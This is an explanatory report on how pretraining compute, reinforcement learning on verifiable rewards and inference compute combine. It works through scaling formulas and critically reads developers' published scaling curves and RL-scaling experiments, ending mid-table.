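# How pretraining scale and reasoning training combine, and what forecasters can conclude from it

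## The three ways to spend compute on a language model

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Developers make one in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict a very large body of text and code. In reasoning training, which became common after 2024, the model works through problems whose answers software can check, and the training procedure rewards the attempts that end in a correct answer. Both stages require compute, meaning arithmetic on specialised chips, and so does running the finished model. A developer with more compute can therefore use it for a bigger pretraining run, more reasoning training, or more work on each answer. Compute used to produce answers is called inference compute.

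Researchers count compute in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Scaling laws are formulas that predict performance or error from compute, model size or data, using constants estimated from past training runs. The best-known scaling law covers pretraining.

### Pretraining

Before training starts, software cuts the text into tokens, which are short words, fragments of longer words, and punctuation marks. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and its 16.2 billion words of web text came to 22.9 billion tokens, or about 1.4 tokens a word. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. The training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters (the billions of numbers inside it) to make the token that actually came next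 slightly more probable. Nobody has to label anything, because the text supplies the right answer at every position.

The penalty for one prediction is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true token. The penalty is 0.22 for a probability of 0.8, 2.3 for a probability of 0.1, and 4.6 for a probability of 0.01. The average penalty over text that the model has not seen is the cross-entropy loss, which this report also calls the pretraining loss and some writers call log-perplexity. Lower is better. A model that gave equal probability to every token in the vocabulary used by Kaplan and colleagues would have a loss of about 10.8. A loss of 1.94 corresponds to giving the true token a probability of about 14% (as a geometric average), which is good when there are tens of thousands of candidates.

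How low the loss gets depends on the size of the model and the amount of text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models, the largest with about 16 billion parameters, and fitted one formula to their final losses:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the lowest possible loss, which even an ideal predictor would have, and it is above zero because no predictor can know exactly what a stranger will write next. The term A/N^a is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^b is the extra loss from its limited training text. The paper gives E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. Most people call this the Chinchilla formula, after the model that the team trained to test the formula's predictions.

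Compute comes in through a rougher formula. Running a model on one token takes about 2N operations, a multiplication and an addition for each parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about 4N more. Kaplan and colleagues therefore count 6N operations per training token, which makes the compute of a whole run

C ≈ 6ND

Take 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, which is the size of Chinchilla itself. The compute is 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.4 × 10^12), or about 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP. The size term works out at 0.083 and the data term at 0.163, so

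L ≈ 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94

Now multiply the compute by ten and split the increase evenly, so that parameters and tokens each grow by the square root of ten, about 3.16. That gives 221 billion parameters and 4.4 trillion tokens, and

L ≈ 1.69 + 0.056 + 0.118 ≈ 1.86

Increasing compute tenfold has lowered the loss by about 0.07, and another tenfold increase would lower it by about 0.05. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that because the exponents are small, even a large increase in compute reduces the loss only modestly.

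Whether 0.07 is a lot depends on what the model can do afterwards, which the formula does not predict. In a post on its pretraining progress, OpenAI reported a log-perplexity of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT-4. That difference of 0.08 separated a model that could converse fluently from one that could make productive use of written-out reasoning. OpenAI measured these losses on its internal code, so they are not directly comparable with Chinchilla's, but they show that a small difference in loss can accompany a large difference in usefulness.

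There is also reason to doubt the published constants. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) reconstructed 240 of the original data points from a chart and found that the published fit did not match them. The original team had rounded its exponents, and its fitting program had stopped too early. The re-fit gives E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085 and exponents of 0.348 and 0.366. With those constants, the two losses in the example become 1.97 and 1.92, so the tenfold increase lowers the loss by 0.05 instead of 0.07. The estimated room for improvement changes more, with the 70-billion-parameter model now 0.16 above the floor instead of 0.25. The same experiments can therefore lead to rather different outlooks for pretraining, depending on the fit.

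Both versions also extrapolate, since the bigger model in the example has about fourteen times as many parameters as the largest model used in the fit. Hoffmann and colleagues had only two comparable large runs to check the fit against, Chinchilla and the earlier Gopher, which had the same training compute, four times the parameters and less than a quarter of the text. Chinchilla clearly beat Gopher, by 67.6% to 60.0% on a broad exam-style test. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) notes that researchers still use the fitting method widely.

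Chinchilla's ratio of 20 training tokens per parameter became a rule of thumb for getting the lowest loss from a fixed training budget, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that it is optimal only for that purpose. A developer who expects heavy use will want a smaller model, which is cheaper to run, and will train it on far more text to compensate. Meta reportedly trained its Llama 3 70B on 15 trillion tokens, over ten times the Chinchilla amount by the count in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024). With the published constants, the formula gives a loss of 1.86 for a model of that size trained on that many tokens, the same as for the 221-billion-parameter model above. The training compute is also about the same, but each output token takes a third as much compute. With the re-fitted constants, the smaller model is slightly worse, at 1.93 against 1.92. So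 the pretraining budget already depends on how much inference the developer expects to pay for.

### Reasoning training

Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text and solves hard problems only occasionally. It tends to do better if it writes out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before the answer. Reasoning training makes successful chains more likely by rewarding the model when its output passes an automatic check, such as a matching answer or a passing test, hence the technical name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards". *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced that name for the last stage of an open training recipe.

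A problem from *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's report on its reasoning model, illustrates the procedure: for a > 1, find the sum of the real solutions of √(a − √(a + x)) = x.

The model first writes 16 separate attempts, which differ because each token is drawn at random from the model's probabilities. Suppose that in twelve of them the model squares the equation twice, gets a fourth-degree equation with four real roots, and answers 0, the sum of those roots. In the other four, it puts the roots back into the original equation, finds that three of them fail, and gives the correct answer, (√(4a − 3) − 1)/2. For example, a = 3 gives x = 1, and √(3 − √4) = 1.

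A program then compares each final answer with the answer key and awards 1 or 0. It ignores the reasoning in between. Next, the procedure scores each attempt against its group:

score = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

With four successes in sixteen, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each correct attempt scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Finally, the procedure adjusts the parameters to make every token of the correct attempts more probable and every token of the wrong ones less probable, with a limit on the size of each step. The model is then slightly more likely to check the roots of a similar equation.

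A success scores higher when it is rarer. If only one attempt had been right, it would have scored +3.87. But if all sixteen attempts fail or all sixteen succeed, every reward equals the mean, every score is zero, and the group contributes nothing to training. *Structure Over Scale* (2026) likewise warns that binary rewards can leave a group without a usable signal. On a problem that the model solves once in 200 tries, about 92% of groups of sixteen contain no success. Reasoning training therefore needs a base model that already succeeds some of the time, and that ability has to come from pretraining.

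DeepSeek ran this procedure on its base model for 10,400 steps, with 32 questions per step and 16 attempts at each question, or about 5.3 million graded attempts in total. From its own measurements, DeepSeek reports that the share of problems solved in one attempt on AIME 2024, a competition for strong high-school mathematicians, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. It also reports that the chains of thought grew much longer, although the model was not rewarded for length.

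This stage uses compute both to write the attempts and to learn from them. By the counting rule above, that takes about 2N plus 6N operations per token, somewhat more than pretraining does. The model also learns much less from each token. In pretraining, 10,000 tokens of ordinary text give it 10,000 corrections, each identifying the right token out of the whole vocabulary, while an attempt of 10,000 tokens is marked right or wrong only once.

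*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) shows that with a yes-or-no reward, k attempts at a problem carry at most k bits of useful information. By that bound, the correctness checks in DeepSeek's entire run carried at most 5.3 million bits, or about 670 kilobytes, which is smaller than many photo files. The reward also doesn't show where an attempt went right. The usual method spreads the credit over every token of the attempt, although *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) finds that only a small fraction of token positions carry the useful signal.

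Some forecasters argue from this sparseness that reinforcement learning will scale poorly, but a result from Morris and colleagues complicates that argument. They let training change only 13 numbers in a model with about 7.6 billion parameters. Reinforcement learning still raised the model's accuracy on school-level word problems from 76% to 91%, while training the same 13 numbers to imitate worked solutions raised it to only 83%. The researchers' explanation is that a reward, though sparse, isolates what matters for the task, whereas a text to imitate mixes this with incidental wording. But the word problems are easy, and similar ones may have been in the pretraining data for this family of models, so the result is weak evidence about hard problems.

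### Inference compute

After training, the parameters stay fixed and compute goes into generating answers. At 2N operations per token, the 70-billion-parameter model in the example uses 1.4 × 10^11 FLOP for each token it writes and 1.4 × 10^15 for a chain of 10,000 tokens. At that rate, it could write about 420 million such chains before using as much compute as its pretraining did. Long chains actually take somewhat more compute than this, because the work per token grows with the length of the text before it.

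One way to spend more inference compute is to let the model write longer chains of thought. DeepSeek's reasoning training lengthened the chains, so some of the jump from 15.6% to 77.9% comes from inference compute that the trained model now spends by default. Comparing scores before and after training does not separate this part of the gain from the rest.

The other way is to make more attempts. The measure here is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass@1 is the chance that a single attempt does. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, then

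pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, show three programming problems on which their model, Codex, had single-attempt chances of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. The formula gives these figures:

| Problem | pass@1 | pass@10 | pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | about 100% | about 100% |
| Middling | 17% | 84% | about 100% |
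| Hard | 0.5% | 5% | 39% |
| Average | 36% | 63% | 80% |

Repetition does little for the easy problem and a great deal for the other two. On the full test of 164 problems, Codex solved 28.8% with one attempt each and 70.2% with 100. (In practice Chen and colleagues generate 200 attempts, count the correct ones, and compute the chance that a random draw of k would include at least one. Putting an estimated p straight into the formula gives a biased answer.)

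Pass@k can overstate a model's practical performance because it assumes that somebody can recognise the correct attempt. A further-trained version of Codex solved 37.7% of the problems with one attempt. With 100 attempts per problem, it solved 77.5% when unit tests selected the answer, but only 44.5% when the researchers had to submit the attempt to which the model gave the highest average probability. Most of the gain from repeated attempts therefore depended on having a checker. In mathematics problems with short final answers, a majority vote can replace the checker, and voting raised the score of DeepSeek's model from 77.9% to 86.7%.

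A ranking by pass@1 can also reverse at higher k. *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* (2024) gives a hypothetical example with three problems. One model solves them with probabilities of 0.001, 0.7 and 0.9, and another with probabilities of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.25. The first model has the higher pass@1, 53% to 13%. At 20 attempts the second model leads, 84% to 67%, because the first almost never solves one of the problems. A training method could therefore raise pass@1 while lowering pass@k, and someone who sees only one figure can easily misjudge what the training did.

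### Reading a logarithmic axis

Charts of scaling usually put compute on a logarithmic horizontal axis. Equal distances on such an axis stand for equal multiples, so the step from 1 to 10 is as wide as the step from 10 to 100. If the vertical axis is an ordinary one, a straight rising line means that every tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, a study of small models trained on chess, fit their reasoning-training results with a line of this kind:

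R = R_ref + B × (log10 C − log10 C_ref)

C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, R is the score, and R_ref is the score at some reference amount of compute, C_ref. B is the gain in score per tenfold increase in compute. Suppose B is ten points and a model scores 40% after one unit of compute. It then reaches 50% at 10 units, 60% at 100 and 70% at 1,000. The first ten-point gain takes 9 extra units and the last takes 900, although the two steps look identical on the chart.

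Such a line must eventually flatten, since no score can exceed 100%. Shen and colleagues treat theirs as the early part of a sigmoid, the S-shaped curve that other researchers fit to longer runs.

Pretraining charts often have a logarithmic vertical axis too. A straight line on such a chart means a power law, in which each tenfold increase in compute cuts the quantity by the same percentage. The Chinchilla formula gives an approximately straight line only after subtracting the floor E, so a wrong estimate of E will bend the line or artificially straighten it.

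A chart with only reasoning-training compute on its horizontal axis also doesn't show how much each step adds to total training compute. If a developer uses 1% of all training compute for reasoning training, increasing that amount tenfold raises the total by 9%, which is worthwhile for almost any gain. If reasoning training already takes up half the total, the same tenfold step multiplies the total by 5.5.

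### Three open questions

The first question is how the stages interact. A better base model gives reinforcement learning more successes to reward, so the value of one stage should depend on the other, but this doesn't tell us by how much. Shen and colleagues ask how to divide a fixed amount of compute between the base model and reinforcement learning. The best division is called the compute-optimal split, and it may change as total compute grows.

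A developer who publishes a rising line as evidence of a new scaling direction has shown only that more compute of some kind helped over some range. The gain could be a level shift, meaning a one-time improvement after which progress resumes its old rate, or a slope change, meaning a lasting change in the rate itself. The two imply very different futures. Pretraining loss cannot distinguish them because, as OpenAI acknowledges, chain-of-thought reasoning drastically raises capability without lowering perplexity.

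The same post from OpenAI predicts further "transformative capabilities" once log-perplexity falls to between 0.68 and 0.7, but adds that its author does not know what they will be. A forecaster who takes this seriously must still decide how much to change an existing forecast, and for which year. That depends largely on how the forecast was made. If it extends a trend that spans several earlier announcements of this sort, the trend already includes some of the promised gain, and adding that part again would count it twice.

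## What developers announced, and the curves they published

Developers have mostly announced gains from reasoning training in product launches. These announcements often include a chart, but the compute axis seldom has units. OpenAI released the first well-known charts in September 2024. In *An Alien Mind*, Jakub Pachocki (2026) recalls that results from an internal OpenAI project called RLSlow had already convinced him and his colleagues in mid-2023 that they could scale the training of reasoning models.

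Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist, and he wrote this three years later, when it was well known that the idea had worked. He gives no scores, curves or model sizes, so his account is weak evidence about how well the early training scaled. The date he gives is more useful, because if outsiders learn of a new direction of scaling more than a year after the developer does, an announcement is a poor guide to when the work began.

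### o1 and its two charts

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) introduced o1 and claimed that its performance improves steadily with more reinforcement learning and with more time spent thinking. Two scatter plots support the claim. Both plot o1's pass@1 on AIME, the high-school mathematics competition, against compute on a logarithmic scale. The first varies training compute and the second varies inference compute, and pass@1 rises steadily in both.

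Neither horizontal axis has numbers, so nobody outside OpenAI can tell from the charts how much compute the first dot represents, or what share of o1's total training the last one represents. The two axes probably also cover very different amounts of compute. A commenter on *o1 A Technical Primer*, a LessWrong post, pointed out that a company can spend tens or hundreds of millions of dollars on training compute and stay in business. Nobody spends that much to run a model on an exam. The philosopher Toby Ord has compared the slopes of OpenAI's charts, but without units the slopes don't show how much compute the next improvement would take.

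OpenAI does not say whether it held answer length fixed across the points on its training chart, so some of the improvement may come from longer answers. DeepSeek's before-and-after scores have the same problem.

The choice of exam matters too. OpenAI's own results table has these pass@1 scores:

| Test | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 9.3% | 74.4% |
| Physics questions (GPQA) | 59.5% | 92.8% |
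| Chemistry questions (GPQA) | 40.2% | 64.7% |
| Biology questions (GPQA) | 61.6% | 69.2% |
| Broad exam-style test (MMLU) | 88.0% | 90.8% |

The o1 model gained the most on AIME. A chart of its biology scores would presumably have been much flatter than the one for AIME, even though biology, unlike MMLU, had plenty of room for improvement. Human raters preferred an early version of o1 to GPT-4o in coding, data analysis and mathematics, but not in some natural-language tasks.

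OpenAI disclosed more about inference compute in competitive programming. It trained a version of o1 further on programming and entered it in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, where contestants may submit 50 solutions per problem. The system wrote many candidates for each problem, chose 50 to submit and scored 213 points. Choosing at random would have averaged 156. With 10,000 submissions per problem and no selection, the model scored 362, which is above the gold-medal threshold. Multiplying the submissions by 200 therefore raised the score far more than selection did, but it relied on the competition's grader to check 10,000 solutions per problem, and real work seldom comes with such a grader.

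Some outsiders tested the released models at once. ARC Prize, which runs a benchmark of abstract visual puzzles, used the same test procedure as for earlier models and found only modest scores, in contrast to those on AIME. But testing a released model checks only one point on the training curve, and OpenAI did not release the intermediate versions. OpenAI worded its own claims fairly carefully, adding that the constraints on scaling reasoning training differ substantially from those of pretraining and that it was still investigating them.

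### GPT-4.5 and o3

Five months later, OpenAI made the opposite kind of announcement, for a model with more pretraining and no reasoning training. In OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025), the company called pretraining and reasoning "two complementary paradigms" and two axes of intelligence. It published no curve and no compute figure. Instead, it compared GPT-4.5 with GPT-4o and with o3-mini, a small reasoning model:

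| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o3-mini (high) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 9.3% | 36.7% | 87.3% |
| Science questions (GPQA) | 53.6% | 71.4% | 79.7% |
| Software repairs (SWE-bench Verified) | 30.7% | 38.0% | 61.0% |
| Freelance coding jobs (SWE-Lancer Diamond) | 23.3% | 32.6% | 10.8% |
| Multilingual general knowledge (MMMLU) | 81.5% | 85.1% | 81.1% |

The small reasoning model scores much higher at mathematics and much lower on the freelance jobs, so the two approaches clearly have different strengths. OpenAI also made the stronger claim that better pretraining gives reasoning training a better foundation, which cannot be tested from the table. Testing it would require giving GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 the same reasoning training and comparing how much each improved, and the announcement contains no such comparison.

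Still, one reason to find the claim plausible is that reinforcement learning needs some successes to reward, and GPT-4.5 solved AIME problems about four times as often as GPT-4o. If every problem were equally hard, sixteen attempts at a problem would all fail 21% of the time with GPT-4o and less than 0.1% of the time with GPT-4.5. Real problems vary a lot in difficulty, so the true difference is hard to estimate. Even if we knew it, we still wouldn't know how much the extra successes improve the trained model.

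Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, called GPT-4.5 proof that pretraining could continue to scale, The Decoder reported. He placed it at the next order of magnitude and claimed that it matched what OpenAI would have projected. OpenAI released neither the projection nor the compute, so outsiders could not check his claim. Many buyers were unimpressed. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI believes that OpenAI itself thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model. Chen and the buyers could both be right, because a model can reach the loss that a scaling law predicts and still disappoint people who wanted it to write code.

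In April 2025, OpenAI claimed in *Introducing OpenAI o3 and o4-mini* that it had pushed "an additional order of magnitude in both training compute and inference-time reasoning" and still saw clear gains. People usually take this to mean that o3 had ten times the training compute of o1. They are probably right, since o1 came before o3 and the announcement's next sentence compares the two. However, OpenAI didn't name the baseline or say whether the compute included pretraining. The quoted sentence also concludes that the models improve the more they think, which is a claim about inference.

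The charts in the written announcement also concern inference. They plot AIME and GPQA scores against the cost of running o1 and o3, and none has training compute on an axis. A customer with access to both models could repeat the comparison, at least for a while (OpenAI has since removed o3 from ChatGPT and deprecated it in the API).

Even if o3's compute were known exactly, the effect of that compute would be uncertain, because OpenAI changed other things at the same time. It used reinforcement learning to teach o3 when and how to use tools such as a web browser and a Python interpreter. With Python, o3 scored 98.4% on the 2025 AIME, and OpenAI warns against comparing scores with tools to scores without them.

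### Grok 4 and Gemini 3

In July 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI reported in *Grok 4* (2025) that it had used its cluster of 200,000 GPUs, the chips that do most AI training, to run reinforcement learning "at pretraining scale". This was the boldest claim so far about the size of reasoning training. xAI described smooth gains over a run that used more than ten times as much compute as had been used previously, and a sixfold improvement in the compute efficiency of training.

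Sources differ on what the factor of ten for Grok 4 refers to. In *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*, Palazzolo takes the baseline to be the reinforcement learning for Grok 3, the previous model. R&D World reported that in the launch video Musk claimed a tenfold increase in training from Grok 2 to Grok 3 and another from Grok 3 to Grok 4, while his co-founder Jimmy Ba claimed ten times as much reinforcement learning as any rival model. The newsletter article *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior* also applies the factor of ten to all of training.

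These versions imply very different increases in compute. Suppose pretraining took 100 units of compute for each model, and reinforcement learning took 10 units for Grok 3 and ten times that, 100 units, for Grok 4. Total training compute then rose from 110 units to 200, a factor of 1.8. For the total to have risen tenfold as well, pretraining must also have grown tenfold, but xAI credits Grok 3 with the big expansion of pretraining and mentions none for Grok 4. If xAI counted the sixfold efficiency gain as part of the factor of ten, the actual increase in computation was less than twofold.

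The accompanying chart plots pass@1 on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields, against a horizontal axis labeled only "Compute". Separate labels mark results without tools, results with tools, and "TTC", which presumably stands for test-time compute, another name for inference compute. The chart therefore combines the effects of more training, tool use and more inference compute per answer. xAI's highest reported score, 50.7% on the text-only questions, came from Grok 4 Heavy, a version that considers several hypotheses in parallel. xAI had also extended its training problems from mathematics and code to many other domains. As the newsletter article noted, xAI published no model card (the usual document on a model's construction and testing) at launch.

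If xAI is right that reinforcement learning has caught up with pretraining in compute, further progress from scaling it up will take much more compute. Increasing reinforcement learning tenfold, from 10 units of compute to 100, adds 90 units to Grok 3's total, and the next tenfold increase, from 100 to 1,000, adds 900 to Grok 4's.

In November 2025, Google claimed a pretraining advance for Gemini 3 but published no scaling curve with the claim. Oriol Vinyals, one of the Gemini project's leaders, wrote on X that the team had made a drastic jump in pretraining, and that the difference between Gemini 2.5 and Gemini 3 was as big as any it had seen. He also credited improvements after pretraining. His statement was notable because he was in a position to know, and because it followed what Transformer described as a year of headlines that scaling was dead. But he gave no loss or compute figures,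 and a jump in pretraining can come from better data or a better architecture as well as from scale. Outsiders can only use Gemini 3 after all its training stages, so they can't isolate the contribution of pretraining.

### Muse Spark

In April 2026, Meta published a fuller set of curves in *Introducing Muse Spark*, which plots pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference scaling for one model.

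Meta had spent nine months rebuilding its pretraining, changing the architecture, the optimisation and the choice of data. To measure the improvement, its researchers trained a series of small models with the new recipe, fitted a scaling law to them, and compared the compute needed to reach a given level of performance. They found that the new recipe could match Llama 4 Maverick, Meta's previous model, with less than a tenth of the compute.

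This claim is about a recipe, but some reports applied it to a model. *Life After Llama*, another newsletter article, says Muse Spark itself matched Maverick with less than a tenth of the training compute. But Meta gives no compute figure for Muse Spark, which may well have used as much as Maverick or more.

On a chart with logarithmic compute, a tenfold saving moves the line left by a factor of ten. If the new line is parallel to the old one, Meta has achieved a level shift, and each further tenfold increase in compute improves performance as much as it did before. If the new line is steeper, the saving grows with scale. Small models are a risky basis for deciding between these. If the fitted line is 10% too steep and the target uses 1,000 times as much compute as the small models, the recipe will need about twice as much compute as the line predicts, and a tenfold saving will shrink to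 a fivefold one. Meta does not give the sizes of the small models or the measure of performance in its text.

Outsiders could check only the Llama 4 Maverick side of the comparison. Meta let anyone download that model, but offered Muse Spark only through its own website and app and a private preview for selected developers. According to *Life After Llama*, Meta also did not disclose Muse Spark's parameter count, architecture or training data.

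Meta reports that, during reinforcement learning, pass@1 and pass@16 both rise linearly with the logarithm of the number of training steps. The pass@16 result addresses the concern that training raises pass@1 at the expense of a model's rarer solutions. Because both rose, Meta concludes that its training improved reliability without reducing the diversity of the model's reasoning.

I would put less weight on this than Meta does, for two reasons.

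The lines show results on training problems, so the model had already received rewards for solving them correctly. Sixteen attempts are also too few to detect the loss of rare solutions. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 tries, its pass@16 is 1.6% and its pass@1,000 is 63%. Training that eliminated the solution entirely would lower pass@16 by only 1.6 points.

A second plot shows that accuracy on problems Meta kept out of training also rises smoothly. This is better evidence that the gains carry over to new problems, although the text does not identify them or describe how closely they resemble the training set.

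Steps are also an imperfect measure of compute, because a step takes more compute when the model writes longer attempts. Suppose that each of the first 100 steps takes one unit of compute and each of the next 900 takes three on average. The number of steps then grows tenfold while compute grows 28-fold, so a gain of ten points per tenfold increase in steps is only about seven points per tenfold increase in compute. DeepSeek disclosed its number of steps and the number of attempts in each, which allows at least a rough conversion, but Meta's text includes neither number.

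Meta calls its gains "predictable", which would be their most valuable property for a forecaster. To demonstrate this, a developer would have to fit a line to the early part of a run, publish the prediction and then show the final result, because a smooth curve drawn after the run is much weaker evidence.

The third set of results concerns thinking time. Meta's training rewards correct answers but penalizes long thinking. On some tests, including AIME, the model first improved by thinking for longer, then shortened its reasoning sharply while still solving the problems, and then lengthened it again and improved further. Meta calls the middle phase "thought compression".

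One fixed penalty can produce all three phases. In a hypothetical example, a correct answer earns 1 point and every 1,000 tokens lowers the score by 0.02.

| Phase | Tokens | Chance of success | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2,000 | 30% | 0.26 |
| Longer thinking | 10,000 | 80% | 0.60 |
| Compression | 4,000 | 75% | 0.67 |
| Longer again | 8,000 | 90% | 0.74 |

Longer thinking is worthwhile at first because it adds so much accuracy. Once the model has made most of the available gains, cutting tokens is more worthwhile. The shorter style then makes each token more productive, so extra tokens become worthwhile again.

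Better reasoning and longer answers may both contribute to the rise in accuracy on o1's training chart. The compression phase helps separate the two. If a model solves the same problems with far fewer tokens, the training must have improved something other than the length of its answers.

Meta also plots performance against waiting time when several copies of the model run in parallel. It reports that they perform better than a single copy does in a comparable time, and that the mode that works this way scored 58% on Humanity's Last Exam. But sixteen copies thinking for a minute use about as much compute as one copy thinking for sixteen minutes, so running them in parallel shortens the user's wait without reducing the compute Meta pays for.

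Meta's charts vary one thing at a time. None compares the same reinforcement learning on a weaker and a stronger base model, so the results don't show how pretraining and reinforcement learning combine. Fortune (2026) reported that Meta plans a "scaling ladder", in which each generation validates the last before the company trains a larger one. Muse Spark is the first model in this sequence, and later ones would test the curves. Meta says Muse Spark still lags in coding and long autonomous tasks.

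### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released less about the training of GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026. In *GPT-6 Astra*, the company attributes the model to years of research and big bets on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment (making a model act as people intend). The description omits how much compute OpenAI used and how it divided that compute between the stages.

Pachocki adds that better pretraining has made OpenAI's models much smarter even when they write out no reasoning. GPT-4.5's improvement over GPT-4o in mathematics was an early example. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, the OpenAI post that contains the company's pretraining losses, he goes further and describes reinforcement learning as one of several ways to elicit abilities latent in the pretrained model.

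If reinforcement learning only elicits what pretraining has created, pretraining limits how far reinforcement learning can go. If the two are independent axes, as in the February 2025 account, either could sustain progress for a while if the other stalled. OpenAI's launch posts contain no experiment that would distinguish between these views.

### How far to trust a developer's own curve

A published curve is decent evidence that one training recipe kept producing gains over the range plotted. OpenAI, xAI and Meta report smooth gains from their own training systems, and DeepSeek reports a large gain with a published method, so the effect is probably real. These curves are less reliable for predicting how the next model will perform.

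The most obvious gap in the published curves is the absolute amount of compute. Without units, a forecaster cannot tell whether the next tenfold increase would take a week on existing chips or require a new data centre.

Failed runs are harder to allow for because readers don't see them. Meta acknowledges that large-scale reinforcement learning is notoriously unstable, and Pachocki describes OpenAI's large training runs as experiments whose results sometimes surprise the company. If a developer tries ten recipes and publishes only the one that scaled, the chart is accurate but misleading about how well an eleventh recipe will scale.

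A straight-line trend on AIME may not carry over to work that software cannot grade, even before the line flattens. Pachocki writes that current algorithms generally improve easily measured abilities faster than ones that are hard to quantify. Launch charts show almost only easily measured abilities, so they probably overstate progress on everything else.

When OpenAI hid o1's raw chains of thought, it cited user experience, competitive advantage and the wish to monitor the model's reasoning without training that reasoning to look acceptable. Pachocki now describes monitoring as the main reason and preventing distillation, in which a competitor trains its own model on another model's outputs, as a secondary one. Those two reasons apply only to the chains of thought. Competition more likely explains why the compute axes have no numbers. OpenAI hesitated to publish even its pretraining losses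 because they would give rivals a clearer picture of its position. Pachocki writes that it published them because shared safety measures had become more urgent.

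## Experiments that scale reinforcement learning alone

The launch charts leave out compute figures, but several research groups have published curves that include them. Each group trains one base model with reinforcement learning for increasingly long periods and plots its score against GPU-hours, attempts or FLOP, so readers can see how much compute each gain took. The models are smaller than frontier models, and most of the training problems are mathematics.

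### The sigmoid law

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, mostly on a model with 8 billion parameters. They trained it on a set of about 53,000 mathematics problems, but kept 1,000 of them out of training. Every 100 steps, the model attempted each of these 1,000 problems 16 times. The researchers found that its average success rate, R, follows an S-shaped sigmoid curve:

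R = R0 + (A − R0) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning so far. R0 is the starting reward, the success rate before reinforcement learning. A is the ceiling that the curve approaches as compute grows. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain. B is the steepness of the curve. Going from a quarter of the total gain to three quarters takes nine times as much compute if B is 1 and three times as much if B is 2.

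Their main test was a single run of 100,000 GPU-hours. They fitted the curve to the first 50,000, leaving out the first 1,500 because early scores are erratic. The extrapolation closely matched the rest of the run, and the fitted ceiling was 64.5%. They repeated the test on Llama 4 Scout, a larger model from Meta, and successfully extrapolated from 16,000 GPU-hours to 45,000.

This was a real test of prediction, though an easier one than it sounds. The fitted midpoint was about 10,900 GPU-hours and the steepness 1.70, so after 50,000 GPU-hours the model had already made

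1 / (1 + (10,900 / 50,000)^1.70) ≈ 93%

of its total gain. By 100,000 it had made 98%. The second half of the run could therefore add only about three points to the success rate. The Scout extrapolation also started at about 90% of the total gain. So we have good evidence that a run which has begun to flatten will go on flattening as the formula predicts, and much less evidence that anyone can foresee the ceiling while the curve is still steep.

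Even with this much data, the estimated ceiling depended on the choice of formula. Khatri and colleagues fitted a power law to the same 50,000 GPU-hours and got a ceiling of 100% when they left out the first 1,500 GPU-hours, but 74% when they left out the first 5,000. The sigmoid gave 64.5% in both cases.

### Ceiling and speed

Khatri and colleagues mainly wanted to know which training recipes were worth scaling up. They first changed a baseline recipe one choice at a time, in runs of roughly 4,000 GPU-hours. Then they combined the best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL and undid those choices one at a time, in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours.

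In the first round, some choices clearly raised the ceiling. One was using more precise numbers in the model's last layer. One program generates the attempts and another trains the model on them, and small rounding differences lead the two to compute different probabilities for the same token. The added precision reduced this mismatch and raised the fitted ceiling from 52% to 61%. Changing the loss function, which converts scores into adjustments of the parameters, also raised the ceiling a lot.

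Other choices, including how to average over attempts and how to normalise their scores, mostly affected speed. Two are harder to classify because the abstract lists them among those that mainly affect speed, but the body of the paper reports that each also raised the ceiling. One sends each parameter update straight to the chips generating attempts, which reduces idle time. The other drops problems once the model solves them at least 90% of the time.

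The second round makes the distinction less clear. Undoing any one choice left the ceiling within two points of ScaleRL's, which is about the margin of error estimated from three repeated runs. Restoring the old loss function reduced the steepness from 2.01 to 1.77 but hardly changed the ceiling. A choice can therefore raise the ceiling of a weak recipe but only speed up a strong one. Part of the reason may be that the baseline became unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours, and a stall looks just like a ceiling in a curve fitted to a short run.

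Longer attempts, larger batches and a larger model did give higher ceilings with the full recipe:

| Run | Midpoint (GPU-hours) | Steepness | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ScaleRL run | 2,542 | 1.92 | 61.0% |
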